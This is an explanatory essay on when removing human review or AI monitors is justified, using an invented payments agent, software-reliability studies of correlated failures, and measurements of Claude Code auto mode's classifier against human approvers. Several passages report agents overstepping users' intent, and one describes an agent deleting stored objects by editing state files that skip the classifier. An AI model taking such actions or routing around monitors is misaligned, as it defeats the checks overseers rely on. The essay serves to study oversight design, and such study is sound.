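# Removing human review and monitors from AI deployments: when it is justified and which safeguards are independent

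## What safeguards surround a deployed AI system, and what counts as removing one?

Companies rarely let a deployed AI system act entirely on its own. An employee approves what the system proposes, a second model scores its outputs, or a program compares an entry with a list. Each is a safeguard, meaning a person, model or program that can stop, correct or report a harmful action by the AI system. As AI systems take on longer tasks, and more of them at once, companies have begun to drop some safeguards or replace people with models. They usually justify this by saying that the remaining safeguards are good enough. A company can check whether this is true, and the answer depends heavily on whether the safeguards fail on the same cases.

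### One payment and three safeguards

Take an invented company that uses an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks in steps with software tools) to pay its suppliers. The agent reads invoices and proposes one million payments a year, of which 1,000 are wrong: a misread amount, a fraudster's bank account, an invoice that the company has already settled. All figures about this company are illustrative. Three safeguards check every proposal:

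- H, a human reviewer, approves or rejects the payment before it takes effect. This is human review.
- M, a monitor, is a trained model that judges the agent's proposals and gives each a score for how suspicious it looks.
- R, a fixed check, is a program with explicit rules. It compares the bank details on the proposal with the vendor record, the company's master list of suppliers and their accounts.

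Suppose a paper merchant sends an invoice for €4,810 and the agent proposes to pay €8,410. R passes the payment because the account number matches the vendor record and R has no rule about amounts. M scores the proposal against the invoice and purchase order on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is 0.7, above the company's alert threshold of 0.5, so the payment goes on hold. H compares the two amounts and rejects it. If the amount had been right but the account number had been a fraudster's, R would have stopped the payment (provided the vendor record was correct), while M and H might well have passed a convincing invoice. Each safeguard checks the payment without access to the others' results, and any one of them can put it on hold. A wrong payment goes out only when all three pass it, which is a joint miss.

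M is a learned component, meaning its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. An auditor can read R's code and work out in advance which payments it will pass, but can only test M and hope that the test cases resemble later ones.

Real deployments combine these safeguards. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an example from Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. In auto mode, a fixed list allows harmless actions such as file reads. Edits inside the project folder are also allowed, because developers can review them later in the version history. A monitor checks shell commands, web requests and most other actions. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over.

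### Misses, false alarms and ways to count them

A safeguard can miss a harmful case or raise a false alarm, which is an objection to a case that was fine. Its miss rate is the share of harmful cases it lets through. If M passes 100 of the 1,000 wrong payments, its miss rate is 10%. When nearly all cases are fine, even a low rate of false alarms adds up. If M objects to 1% of the 999,000 correct payments, it raises 9,990 false alarms a year and catches 900 wrong payments, so about eleven in twelve of its alarms are false and waste the time of whoever checks them.

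Designers can usually reduce a monitor's false alarms if they accept more misses. Auto mode's monitor has two stages, a quick filter and a slower second look at whatever the filter flags. Anthropic found that the second look cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% on 10,000 real actions by its own staff's agents. It also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on a separate set of actions in which the agent had overstepped what the user wanted. That set held only 52 actions, so the miss rates are rough, but an increase is to be expected because the second look can only release flagged actions, and it will release some harmful ones too.

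One way for a company to learn such rates in its own setting is to run a new safeguard in shadow mode, recording its verdicts without acting on them and comparing them with those of the existing safeguard. Anthropic recommends that most customers start this way with its tool for approving code changes, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026). GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes a weaker version. The model's assessment has no formal effect until an administrator allows it, but it appears in a comment that the human reviewer can read, and a reviewer who has read it no longer gives an independent verdict.

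The other method is a sampled audit, in which people examine a random portion of cases afterward, more carefully than routine review allows. It works poorly for rare errors. If twenty wrong payments a year get past all three safeguards, an audit of 10,000 of the million payments will most likely find none of them.

### Before, during and after the action

H, M and R all act before money moves. Accountants call such controls preventive, and they call controls that find an error afterwards detective. *Federal Internal Control Standards*, the rules that the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) sets for federal agencies, lists data matching and supervisory approval as preventive controls against improper payments, and post-payment reviews and recovery audits as detective ones. GAO tells managers to consider preventive controls first. Where a manager cannot put one in place, the detective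 controls have to be stronger and faster, because finding an error helps only if somebody can still correct it.

Other safeguards act while the action is under way. Claude Code can run commands in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what a command can reach. Anthropic's *Permission modes* distinguishes this sandbox from the setting that determines whether the agent asks before running a command. The payments company could get something similar to a sandbox from a bank account with a daily limit, which would cap the loss from wrong payments but not detect them.

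A company can replace a check made before an action with one made afterwards and still count the same number of safeguards, so timing matters when judging a removal. If a quarterly audit replaces H, the check before payment, the company still has three safeguards, but one of them now finds wrong payments up to three months after the money has gone.

### The forms of removal

The simplest way to remove a safeguard is to switch it off and put nothing in its place. The payments company does this when it switches off R because the vendor record is out of date and R keeps holding legitimate payments. Claude Code users can do much the same by choosing a mode that bypasses permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions start that way, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

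A company may also replace a person with a model. Auto mode does this for the approval of single commands, and OpenAI offers a comparable automatic reviewer for its coding agent, Codex. Outside software, EMARKETER's *Meta leans on AI to police content at scale* reports that Meta is cutting back on contracted content moderators in favour of AI, while people keep decisions such as account appeals. If the payments company replaces H with a second monitor, it has two learned components and one fixed check. The two monitors may have learned the same blind spots, even though a diagram of the system would show as many safeguards as before.

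Reviewing only a sample removes human review from every case outside it. If H checks a random 20,000 of the million payments, H will see about 20 of the 1,000 wrong ones and cannot stop the rest. Reviewers can catch far more errors if cases are chosen by risk. *Tool Approval*, documentation from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives a simple example in which a person approves shell and Python commands and everything else passes automatically. Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim, writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, similarly suggest that a chatbot that tells people where to find a form may need only periodic oversight, while one that approves reimbursements may need a person in the process. But the review then depends on whoever or whatever chooses the cases. If M picks the payments that H sees, H cannot catch a wrong payment that M scored as ordinary.

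A raised alert threshold is harder to spot. The company raises M's threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 to reduce the queue, and the €8,410 payment, which scored 0.7, no longer triggers an alert, even though the model hasn't changed. Mark Zuckerberg announced a similar change at Meta in January 2025, when he said its content filters would "require much higher confidence before taking down content" (quoted in Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation*). Accepting more misses in return for fewer wrongful removals may be reasonable, but it removes protection.

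A vendor can also remove a safeguard by changing a default. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began starting new Claude Code sessions in auto mode for subscribers on its individual and team plans. Previously, the agent had asked before running commands. Users who had pinned another setting kept it, but Anthropic made the decision for those who had never opened the settings. GitHub, by contrast, left its model's ability to approve code off until an administrator turns it on.

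### Removals that nobody decides

Some safeguards lapse while every document still lists them. A reviewer stops reading. Fern Halper, an industry analyst whom TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions* quotes, separates people who reason about the work from people who look at outputs and click "approved". Software logs the same click for both. (Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, though most of those prompts are probably harmless.)

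Exceptions can also make a safeguard largely ineffective. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and Anthropic says the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Some of these rules are broader than they look, since permission to run any Python script is in practice permission to run almost anything. Auto mode, which replaces the human reviewer with a model, disregards such broad rules and so brought some actions back under review.

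A rule can also stop working as its writer intended. A software team may require one approval for each code change, assuming that a person will give it. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* points out that GitHub can count a bot's approval toward this requirement, so the writer and approver of a change stay separate only if the rule requires a human approver.

Upgrading the agent is perhaps the least visible way to remove a safeguard. The payments company installs a newer model as its agent and leaves M unchanged. The company measured M's miss rate on the old agent's mistakes, and the new agent's mistakes may be fewer but harder to recognise. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) take it as a working assumption that supervising a system more capable than its overseer is difficult, and that the difficulty grows with the gap. They have far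 more powerful systems in mind than a payments agent, and this is an assumption rather than a measured result, but it is reason enough to test M again after the upgrade. Similarly, GAO already requires federal managers to review their controls promptly after any significant change in a process, including changes of staff or technology.

### Why companies remove safeguards

The first problem with human review is volume. If H spends one minute on each payment, a million payments take about 16,700 hours, or roughly ten full-time reviewers. Each reviewer would see a wrong payment about once every seventeen hours, which makes it hard to stay alert. Software teams have the same problem. Code output per engineer at Anthropic grew 200% in a year, and Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes human review as a bottleneck in which many changes get a skim. ITPro's *Anthropic's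 new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* quotes a post in which Anthropic told customers that approving every change is "easy to keep up with when people write every line".

Delay matters even when there are plenty of reviewers, because an agent that could work for hours sits idle until someone answers a prompt. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* says that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the earlier default. Monitors also cost money because each verdict takes computation, which is one reason auto mode runs its slower second check only on flagged actions.

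Fatigue gives companies a different kind of reason to remove human review, because it implies that the review has already become less effective. If the reviewer approves everything, removing them saves money and loses little protection. Most of this testimony comes from a company that sells the replacement, so the reported size of the gains deserves some caution, but the pressures are easy to believe.

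### Two arguments for removal

None of these reasons shows that a removal is safe. To argue that it is, companies tend to rely on one of two arguments, which they often conflate.

The argument from small marginal catch is that the safeguard to be removed catches little that the others miss. The marginal catch of H is the number of wrong payments that H stops and both M and R would have let through. The argument from independence is that the remaining safeguards are independent and therefore enough. M and R are independent if a miss by one does not make a miss by the other more likely.

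Either can be true while the other is false. Here are two illustrative years at the payments company, each with 1,000 wrong payments:

| | M misses | R misses | Both miss | H stops, of those | Wrong payments made with H | Without H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year A | 250 | 300 | 200 | 5 | 195 | 200 |
| Year B | 100 | 200 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 20 |

In year A the argument from small marginal catch holds, because H stops only five payments that would otherwise have gone out. But M and R are far from independent. They have 200 misses in common, and independence would predict about 75. Dismissing H does little harm, but the company has a serious problem either way. In year B, M and R have as many misses in common as independence predicts (R passes 20% of the 100 payments that M passes), but dismissing H multiplies the number of wrong payments by ten.

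The conclusion of the argument from independence also does not follow from independence alone. If two independent safeguards each miss half of the wrong payments, 250 out of 1,000 get through. Whether even 20 is acceptable depends on how much money those payments move and whether the company can get it back.

To show that H's marginal catch is small, a company needs a record of the payments that M and R passed but H rejected, and someone has to confirm which rejections were right. The company's logs can supply that record, but only while H is still reviewing. A claim of independence requires knowing which wrong payments M and R both passed. H's catches reveal some of them. The ones H also missed look like ordinary payments in every log, so the company can find them only through supplier complaints, audits, or tests in which it plants wrong payments.

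A model that catches more problems than the person it replaces can still let through some that the person might have stopped. A higher catch rate therefore doesn't show that removing the person is justified, or that the remaining safeguards are independent.

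## What does independence mean, and how much protection does it add?

The share of wrong payments that gets past both M and R is M's miss rate times R's miss rate *among the payments that M missed*. In year A at the payments company, R missed 80% of those payments, compared with 30% of wrong payments overall. These two rates are equal only if M and R are independent, so multiplying the safeguards' overall miss rates gives the right answer only in that case.

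The miss rates of two safeguards don't determine how often both miss the same error. Suppose that H and M each miss 69 of 1,000 wrong payments. The number that both miss could be anything from 0 to 69. If their misses are independent, the expected number is slightly under 5.

Engineers have often used the word more loosely. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, complains that builders of fault-tolerant systems spoke of developing versions "independently" to create "independent" versions that would fail "independently". The payments company could make the same mistake. H and M may belong to different departments, run on different budgets and never see each other's verdicts. That separation is useful, but it doesn't make their misses independent.

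### Hard cases are hard for everyone

In the 1980s some engineers hoped to protect aircraft and reactors from programming errors by having several teams write the same program separately and running all the versions side by side. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why programs from teams that never speak to each other can still be expected to fail together. Their argument carries over to safeguards in four steps:

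1. Every case has a difficulty, which is the probability that a safeguard of a given kind misses it. A payment for twice the invoiced amount might have a difficulty of 1%, and an expertly forged invoice 60%.
2. Take one case and suppose that H and M judge it separately. The probability that both miss it is the product of its two difficulties. For the forged invoice this is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%.
3. The joint miss rate is the average of these products over all wrong payments.
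4. The average of a product usually differs from the product of the averages. The difference is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together.

This gives the formula:

joint miss rate = (H's miss rate × M's miss rate) + covariance of their difficulties

The covariance is positive when cases that are hard for H also tend to be hard for M. The general form with the covariance comes from Littlewood and Miller (1989). Eckhardt and Lee considered the special case in which each case is equally hard for every version, so the covariance becomes the variance of difficulty across cases. That variance is zero if all cases are equally hard and positive otherwise.

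We can apply this to H and M, leaving R aside. Of the 1,000 wrong payments in this illustrative year, 900 are easy and 100 are hard, and the same ones are hard for both.

| | Wrong payments | Miss rate of each | H alone misses | M alone misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 900 | 1% | 9 | 9 | 0.09 |
| Hard | 100 | 60% | 60 | 60 | 36 |
| All | 1,000 | 6.9% | 69 | 69 | about 36 |

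If misses were independent, we would expect 1,000 × 0.069 × 0.069, or about 5 joint misses. The other 31 come from the covariance, which is the average squared distance between each group's miss rate and the overall rate of 6.9%, weighted by group size. The miss rate is 5.9 percentage points below the overall rate for easy payments and 53.1 points above it for hard ones, so the covariance is 0.9 × 0.059² + 0.1 × 0.531², or 0.0313. That is 31 payments in 1,000, and nearly all of it comes from the hard group.

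M's misses show the same pattern. Of the 69 wrong payments that M misses, 60 are hard, so a miss by M is strong evidence that the payment is hard. H misses 52% of the wrong payments that M has missed, compared with 6.9% of all wrong payments.

### What this does to a removal

If the company dismisses H, the number of wrong payments that go out rises from about 36 to 69, an increase of 33. Someone who assumed H and M were independent would have expected an increase of 64, from 5 to 69. H stops 931 wrong payments a year, but M would have stopped all but 33 of them without H.

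So far this favours removal, but 69 wrong payments a year get through without H on either assumption, because only M's own miss rate then matters. The correlation changes the starting point. The company believed that 5 wrong payments a year were getting through when the expected number was 36, about seven times as many. Removing H seems to do little harm because the protection was already weak, and a manager who hears only that removal lets through 33 more may never learn about the first 36.

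A correlated safeguard can also add less protection than a much cruder independent one. Suppose the company replaces H with a clerk who phones the supplier about a random half of all payments and never gets the answer wrong. The clerk misses 50% of wrong payments, against 6.9% for H. But the clerk's choice of payments doesn't depend on how convincing an invoice looks, so the clerk halves M's misses, from 69 to about 35, which is very slightly better than H does. Calling suppliers about half a million payments would be far too expensive in practice, but the example shows that a safeguard's overall miss rate can be a poor guide to its marginal catch.

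How much this matters depends on how unevenly difficulty is spread across cases. Eckhardt and Lee give the example of two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another, with both conditions equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, and both land tails 26% of the time, barely more than the 25% expected if they were independent. The gap becomes large when safeguards handle most cases almost perfectly and a few badly, as most decent safeguards presumably do.

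Even when programs rarely fail, their tendency to fail on the same inputs can greatly reduce the benefit of running several. Eckhardt and Lee modeled a population of programs that fail on average 2 times in 10,000, where even the hardest inputs cause only a tenth of the programs to fail. In their model, taking the majority answer of five versions made failures about a hundred times rarer. If the versions had failed independently, failures would have become more than a hundred thousand times rarer. Getting below one failure in a billion took seventeen versions, but five would have been enough if failures were independent.

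The formula also depends on the second step, in which H and M judge each case separately. If H sees M's score first and tends to follow it, they may miss the same payments even among those of equal difficulty, and the number both miss rises above 36. At worst, H approves whatever M approves, and all 69 get through.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies the same formula to one AI model that writes code and another that checks it. He argues that a shared training base increases the covariance because the second model tends to classify as normal the kinds of flaws that the first tends to produce. He presents this as a hypothesis that has yet to be tested in settings where models write, defend and attack the same software, though related measurements are consistent with it.

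### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Eckhardt and Lee's argument shows what to expect if difficulty varies. The best-known test of whether it varies enough to matter is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program from the same specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students could consult any books but were not allowed to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment, and each got a different set so that the tests would not filter out shared mistakes.

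Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program. The programs were reliable, with six never failing and an average failure rate of about 7 in 10,000. But on 1,255 inputs, more than one program failed. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would predict about 126 such inputs, a tenth as many. On two inputs, eight programs failed. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level by a wide margin.

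Programmers at different universities who had never discussed the problem made the same mistakes, and Knight and Leveson did not find that ambiguities in the specification had caused them. Some programmers checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing whether the angle between them is zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a line. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in pure mathematics but goes wrong when a computer rounds.

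The result annoyed advocates of the method, above all Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and some of his former students. They said that Knight and Leveson had used a casual programming process, student programmers and too little testing. They argued that a stricter process would have removed most of the faults, and that a UCLA experiment with six programs had turned up only one pair of identical faults among the 82 found before acceptance.

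In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson answered that a test of independence must check whether programs fail on the same inputs, not count identical faults. In their own experiment, quite different faults, sometimes in unrelated parts of the code, had made programs fail together. They found no sign that the UCLA experiment had tested for this. They also cited a NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities, in which one of the critics took part. That study used a development process close to UCLA's and also found that failures were not independent.

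Knight and Leveson seem to have the better of this exchange on independence. The critics have a reasonable point about scale, since the programs ran to between 327 and 1,004 lines, and the original paper itself warns that the result may not extend to other applications. But nobody in the dispute produced a set of programs and showed that they failed independently. A follow-up by Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) suggests that minor changes to the development environment would do little to reduce the shared failures. (Two groups have since repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and also found substantial shared failure.)

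The experiment shows that a second version can greatly reduce failures, though people sometimes cite it as proof that a second version is useless. The published counts imply that a single program failed on about 700 of the million inputs on average, while a randomly chosen pair failed together on about 13. If either program could have stopped the error alone, as H and M can, adding a second would have removed about 98% of the failures. Multiplying the failure rates, which assumes independence, would have predicted fewer than one joint failure per pair, so the second program helped far less than that calculation suggests.

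The average benefit of combining safeguards may also be a poor guide to what a company's particular pair adds. In *Modelling software design diversity*, a review of this research, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out that groups of three programs voting by majority were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, but some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

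### Different methods can beat independence

Eckhardt and Lee's model is pessimistic because it assumes that everyone finds the same cases hard. Littlewood and Miller considered versions deliberately built in different ways, for example with different programming languages or testing methods. Each method then has its own pattern of difficulty, and the covariance between these patterns need not be positive.

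Suppose the payments company replaces M with another monitor that also misses 69 of the 1,000 wrong payments. The new monitor misses only 1% of the 100 payments that are hard for H, but 60% of a different 100 that H finds easy. Each group of 100 now contributes 100 × 0.6 × 0.01, or 0.6 joint misses, and the remaining 800 contribute about 0.1. The total is 1.3, compared with 5 under independence and 36 with the old monitor, even though neither safeguard has a lower miss rate than before.

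Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could currently justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation for two sets of experimental data. It was positive for Knight and Leveson's programs and negative for an experiment with deliberately inserted errors, but Littlewood and colleagues call the second case rather contrived.

If two kinds of safeguard differ and a company has no reason to prefer two of the first kind to two of the second, then one of each is better on average than either matching pair. This more practical result doesn't require a negative covariance. Littlewood illustrates it with invented failure data for two types of hardware component. Two of type A fail together with an estimated probability of 9.1%, two of type B with 7.6%, and one of each with 6.6%. If failures were independent, the figure for the mixed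 pair would be 2.9%, so mixing the types helps but falls well short of independence.

This advice has limits. A different safeguard can be so much worse that the difference doesn't make up for it, and the best pair may not include the best single safeguard. The guarantee applies when any one safeguard can stop the harm, but if a majority has to object, mixing methods can make things worse.

### Shared causes and the beta factor

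Two safeguards sometimes miss the same case for a reason that has little to do with how hard the case is. Suppose the payments company's purchase-order database loads last year's prices overnight. H and M both check invoices against it, so both approve payments at the wrong price all day. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several safeguards fail because of one shared cause.

Reliability engineers rarely have enough data to model each possible cause, so they often use a single number, the beta factor. This is the probability that, when one component fails, the others have also failed through a common cause. Suppose it is 0.1 for H and M, which each miss 69 of 1,000 wrong payments. Then 6.9 of those misses have a common cause and get past both. The model treats the other 62.1 misses of each safeguard as independent, so both miss about 4 more payments (1,000 × 0.0621²). In total,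 about 11 wrong payments get past both safeguards, more than double the number expected under full independence.

Common causes matter more as the safeguards improve. If both safeguards become ten times better and the beta factor stays the same, each misses 6.9 payments. About 0.7 of these get past both because of a common cause, and only 0.04 do so through independent misses. The total is fifteen times what independence predicts.

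Littlewood gives a range of 0.07 to 0.4 for the beta factors on which some data existed, but all the data came from hardware, so the range does not carry over to people and monitors. He also cites an example from the engineering literature of how shared causes of failure affect how reliable each component must be. In the example, a system works if at least two of its three components work, and the designer wants it to fail less than 0.1% of the time. If the components fail independently, each may fail 1.8% of the time. With a realistic allowance for common causes, each may fail only 0.5% of the time.

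Littlewood's main doubt is whether the beta factor stays constant. Improving each safeguard may remove its individual faults but leave the shared ones, which would raise the factor. He found little hard evidence either way. The factor also doesn't show whether safeguards failed together because of a shared event or because the same cases were hard for both. In the example with 36 joint misses, a beta factor of about 0.5 would fit, although no database had failed and the same payments were just hard for both H and M. The company can repair a failed database, but shared difficulty calls for a safeguard that works in another way.

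### When another layer helps

Defence in depth is the practice of putting several safeguards between a hazard and the harm. In *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, OscarD (2025) explains when this can be a bad use of resources. His first reason is that safeguards can be correlated, as when alarms, cameras and digital locks all depend on one power supply. At the payments company, adding a second monitor with the same hard cases as H and M would reduce the joint misses from 36 to about 22, and adding a third would reduce them to about 13. Each addition costs as much as the last but removes fewer wrong payments. If the safeguards were independent, we would expect less than one joint miss after the first addition.

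Safeguards can miss more when an attacker chooses the cases. Honest mistakes arrive in whatever mixture the suppliers produce, but a fraudster can send a few small invoices, see which ones the company pays, and send more of that kind. If all 1,000 wrong payments were of the hard type, H and M would together miss 360 of them, even though neither had become any worse. OscarD argues that one very strong layer can be better than many weak ones against a sufficiently capable attacker, who gets through any number of weak layers with little extra effort.

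The rule for combining verdicts can also cancel the benefit. Suppose the company uses a panel of monitors with the same difficulties as M and stops a payment only if most of them object. One monitor lets 69 wrong payments through, three let through 65, five 68 and seven 71. Each monitor misses a hard payment 60% of the time, so a larger panel is more likely to miss it by majority vote. Eckhardt and Lee describe this effect and note that there can be a best number of versions beyond which adding more does harm.

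OscarD points out that adding layers also creates more interactions between them and a greater chance that somebody overlooks a mistake in the system as a whole. If any single layer can stop a payment, each one adds its own false alarms.

A correlated layer can still add protection. H stops 33 of the 69 wrong payments that M misses. Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment with programs built to commercial standards in which a second version masked about 70% of the first version's failures. Another commenter on OscarD's post argues from safety engineering that no barrier is perfect, so even an excellent one needs a second behind it.

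OscarD himself notes that a layer which won't stop an attack may still delay it, make it harder or alert the defenders. This is probably the best argument for keeping H. A fraudster who sends five hard invoices has only about a 0.6% chance of getting all of them past both H and M, if the outcomes for each invoice are independent. They are not independent for near copies of one forgery, because a monitor that passes the first will probably pass the rest. When H rejects an invoice, the company learns the fraudster's account number and can look for other payments to it, including those already sent. It also learns that M has a weakness, which it would have 33 fewer chances a year to discover without H's rejections.

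## How much does a human reviewer catch?

The payments example assumes that H misses 6.9% of wrong payments, an invented figure that is probably too low. When a research vendor tested 1,053 people who were approving an AI agent's commands, 86% let a dangerous one through.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic published this test in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code. It recruited paid professional testers for a coding study, where they worked with the agent in an environment set up for the study and answered its permission prompts. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the prompt did not run anything dangerous. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Anthropic then compared their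 answers with the verdicts of auto mode's classifier, the monitor that replaces the human approver, on the same commands.

Of the 1,053 commands, the testers blocked 143 (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Testers blocked the dangerous command about 17% of the time when it came early in a session and about 5% of the time when it came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

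This decline is usually called approval fatigue, meaning that people who have to approve one thing after another stop reading what they approve. But fatigue can explain only a small part of the result, because testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the decline is a difference between testers, not a change measured in the same tester over time. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when the command appeared. If testers who clicked quickly were more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt, some of the decline occurred because they made up more of the group tested late in a session.

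The 97% approval rate among Claude Code's real users is up from 93% in Anthropic's earlier post about auto mode. A high approval rate isn't evidence of carelessness by itself, since a perfect reviewer at the payments company would approve 99.9% of payments. Claude Code users do reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before it starts work. Plans give people more to disagree with than single commands do, so the gap between the two rates doesn't reflect attention alone, but it does suggest that users will read a proposal when their answer shapes the work.

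The settings data is stronger evidence that many users had removed much of their own review before Anthropic changed the default. Among active command-line users, about 5% have a standing rule that allows every shell command, and another 43% have one that allows any script in a language such as Python. At some point, 62% had either bypassed prompts entirely or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

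### What the reviewer adds to the classifier

Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person approved, and that people blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. With the two totals, this is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

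Adding the human reviewer to the classifier reduces the number of dangerous commands that get through from 116 to 110, a marginal catch of 6. The classifier's marginal catch is 800.

If people's misses had been independent of the classifier's, people would have blocked about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, but they blocked only 6. If we treat every session as a separate trial, chance alone would produce a shortfall this large less than 1% of the time. However, Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands the vendor used, and many repeats would weaken that calculation. A likely explanation, similar to the one Eckhardt and Lee gave for programs, is that some commands look more alarming than others, and the few obvious enough for a distracted person to notice were also obvious to the classifier.

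When one safeguard misses nearly everything, the number of joint misses is weak evidence about whether the two are independent. If the reviewer and the monitor were independent, about 100 commands would get past both, and 110 did. That small difference makes them look closer to independent than their catches do, but the number could not have gone above 116 even if the reviewer had approved everything.

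For a company deciding whether to keep this kind of reviewer, the 6 matters more than the 13.6%. If H performed like the testers and M like the classifier, then out of 1,000 wrong payments, H would stop about 6 that M would have let through. Each of those 6 would take nearly 3,000 hours of review. These figures are illustrative, and a company might still pay for that review if one of the 6 payments could bankrupt it. In most cases the money would do more good elsewhere, perhaps on stopping some of the 110 wrong payments that neither safeguard catches.

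A better reviewer who caught 60% of dangerous commands, independently of the classifier, would have stopped about 70 of the 116. These reviewers added little under these conditions, but that doesn't show that a person can add nothing to a good monitor.

### Doubts about the comparison

Anthropic sells the product and has an interest in fewer interruptions. It reports that adopters of auto mode on its business plans ship about 25% more code changes. Anthropic published the counts, so anyone can rebuild the table, but someone else still needs to repeat the study. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer writing about the announcement on his blog, accepts that constant approval makes people careless and notes that the classifier still missed 11%. He also wants independent confirmation of the announcement's separate claim about resistance to malicious instructions hidden in what the agent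 reads. Two outside firms, Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs, attacked auto mode in tests for Anthropic, but the published results include no comparison with human reviewers.

The testers had no stake in the code. A developer who might lose a week's work has more reason to read a command than someone paid to finish a session in a test environment. The study therefore probably understates how much people catch on their own projects. It is unclear by how much, because real developers also face far more prompts, and the settings data suggests that many of them would rather not read any.

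The choice of commands also left out the kind of case in which a human reviewer should have the greatest advantage. A clearly dangerous command tests whether a reviewer recognises danger, which the classifier does well. In its earlier post, Anthropic examined the classifier's misses on real cases and found that it had usually detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to the action. A user who asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) knows whether that included overwriting the shared history, but a monitor has to infer it. The testers had little chance to use such knowledge.

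The study also measured hurried approval, not trained review. Anthropic's earlier post said that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who check every action carefully, and its August announcement still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Yet auto mode has become the default more widely than that advice suggests. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. In October, Anthropic said auto mode would become the default in most other Claude apps for individual and team subscribers, though the data came only from Claude Code.

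Anthropic compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for. A model graded harm on a ten-point scale, and "seriously harmful" meant a score of at least 7, roughly the level of deleting rows from a production database.

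This comparison points in the same direction as the experiment, but it is much weaker evidence. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may differ in their projects and habits. The sample covers only flagged sessions from accounts that had agreed to share data. If the pipeline flags a larger share of auto mode sessions, including many minor ones, the percentage of flagged sessions with serious harm falls even if auto mode prevents no harm. A company can't use the comparison to estimate how often serious harm occurs per session in either mode.

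### Actions that the classifier never examines

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich tested auto mode independently in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests in which the user's aim is clear but its limits are easy to overstep. In one, the user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a computing cluster where other people's jobs have very similar names. The other tasks involve deleting old code branches, restarting services and removing stored files. For each request, a fixed rule determines which targets the agent may act on.

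The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them were unsafe. Auto mode let 115 of these through, a miss rate of 81%. The misses had two quite different sources:

| | Actions | Unsafe | Unsafe and allowed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examined by the classifier | 160 | 91 | 64 | 70.3% |
| File edits that skip the classifier | 93 | 51 | 51 | 100% |
| All | 253 | 142 | 115 | 81.0% |

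Having developers inspect edits to the project folder afterwards works for source code, but in the benchmark the folder also held files that recorded the state of jobs and storage. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting a stored object, it often edited the file that listed the objects, which had much the same effect. The agent used whatever tool was available, and Ji and colleagues don't think it was trying to evade the check.

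The previous default asked the user before the agent modified files or ran commands. Auto mode replaces the user with a monitor for commands, but for edits inside the project it removes the check before the action and leaves only the possibility of a later one. The 89% figure doesn't cover the change for edits, because it comes from commands that the classifier examined.

As Ji and colleagues say, AmPermBench is a stress test, and its 81% miss rate doesn't contradict the 17% that Anthropic reported for real cases. They deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets close together, used one model, and ran each request once in a simulated environment. Another model judged the actions and agreed with a human checker on 44 of 50. The results describe auto mode as of April 2026, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier, for example by showing it whether a command would discard unsaved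 work. The study also had no human reviewers, so a person clicking through the same prompts might have done no better. Still, it shows that the classifier's miss rate can vary widely with the kind of case.

### A test in which people did better

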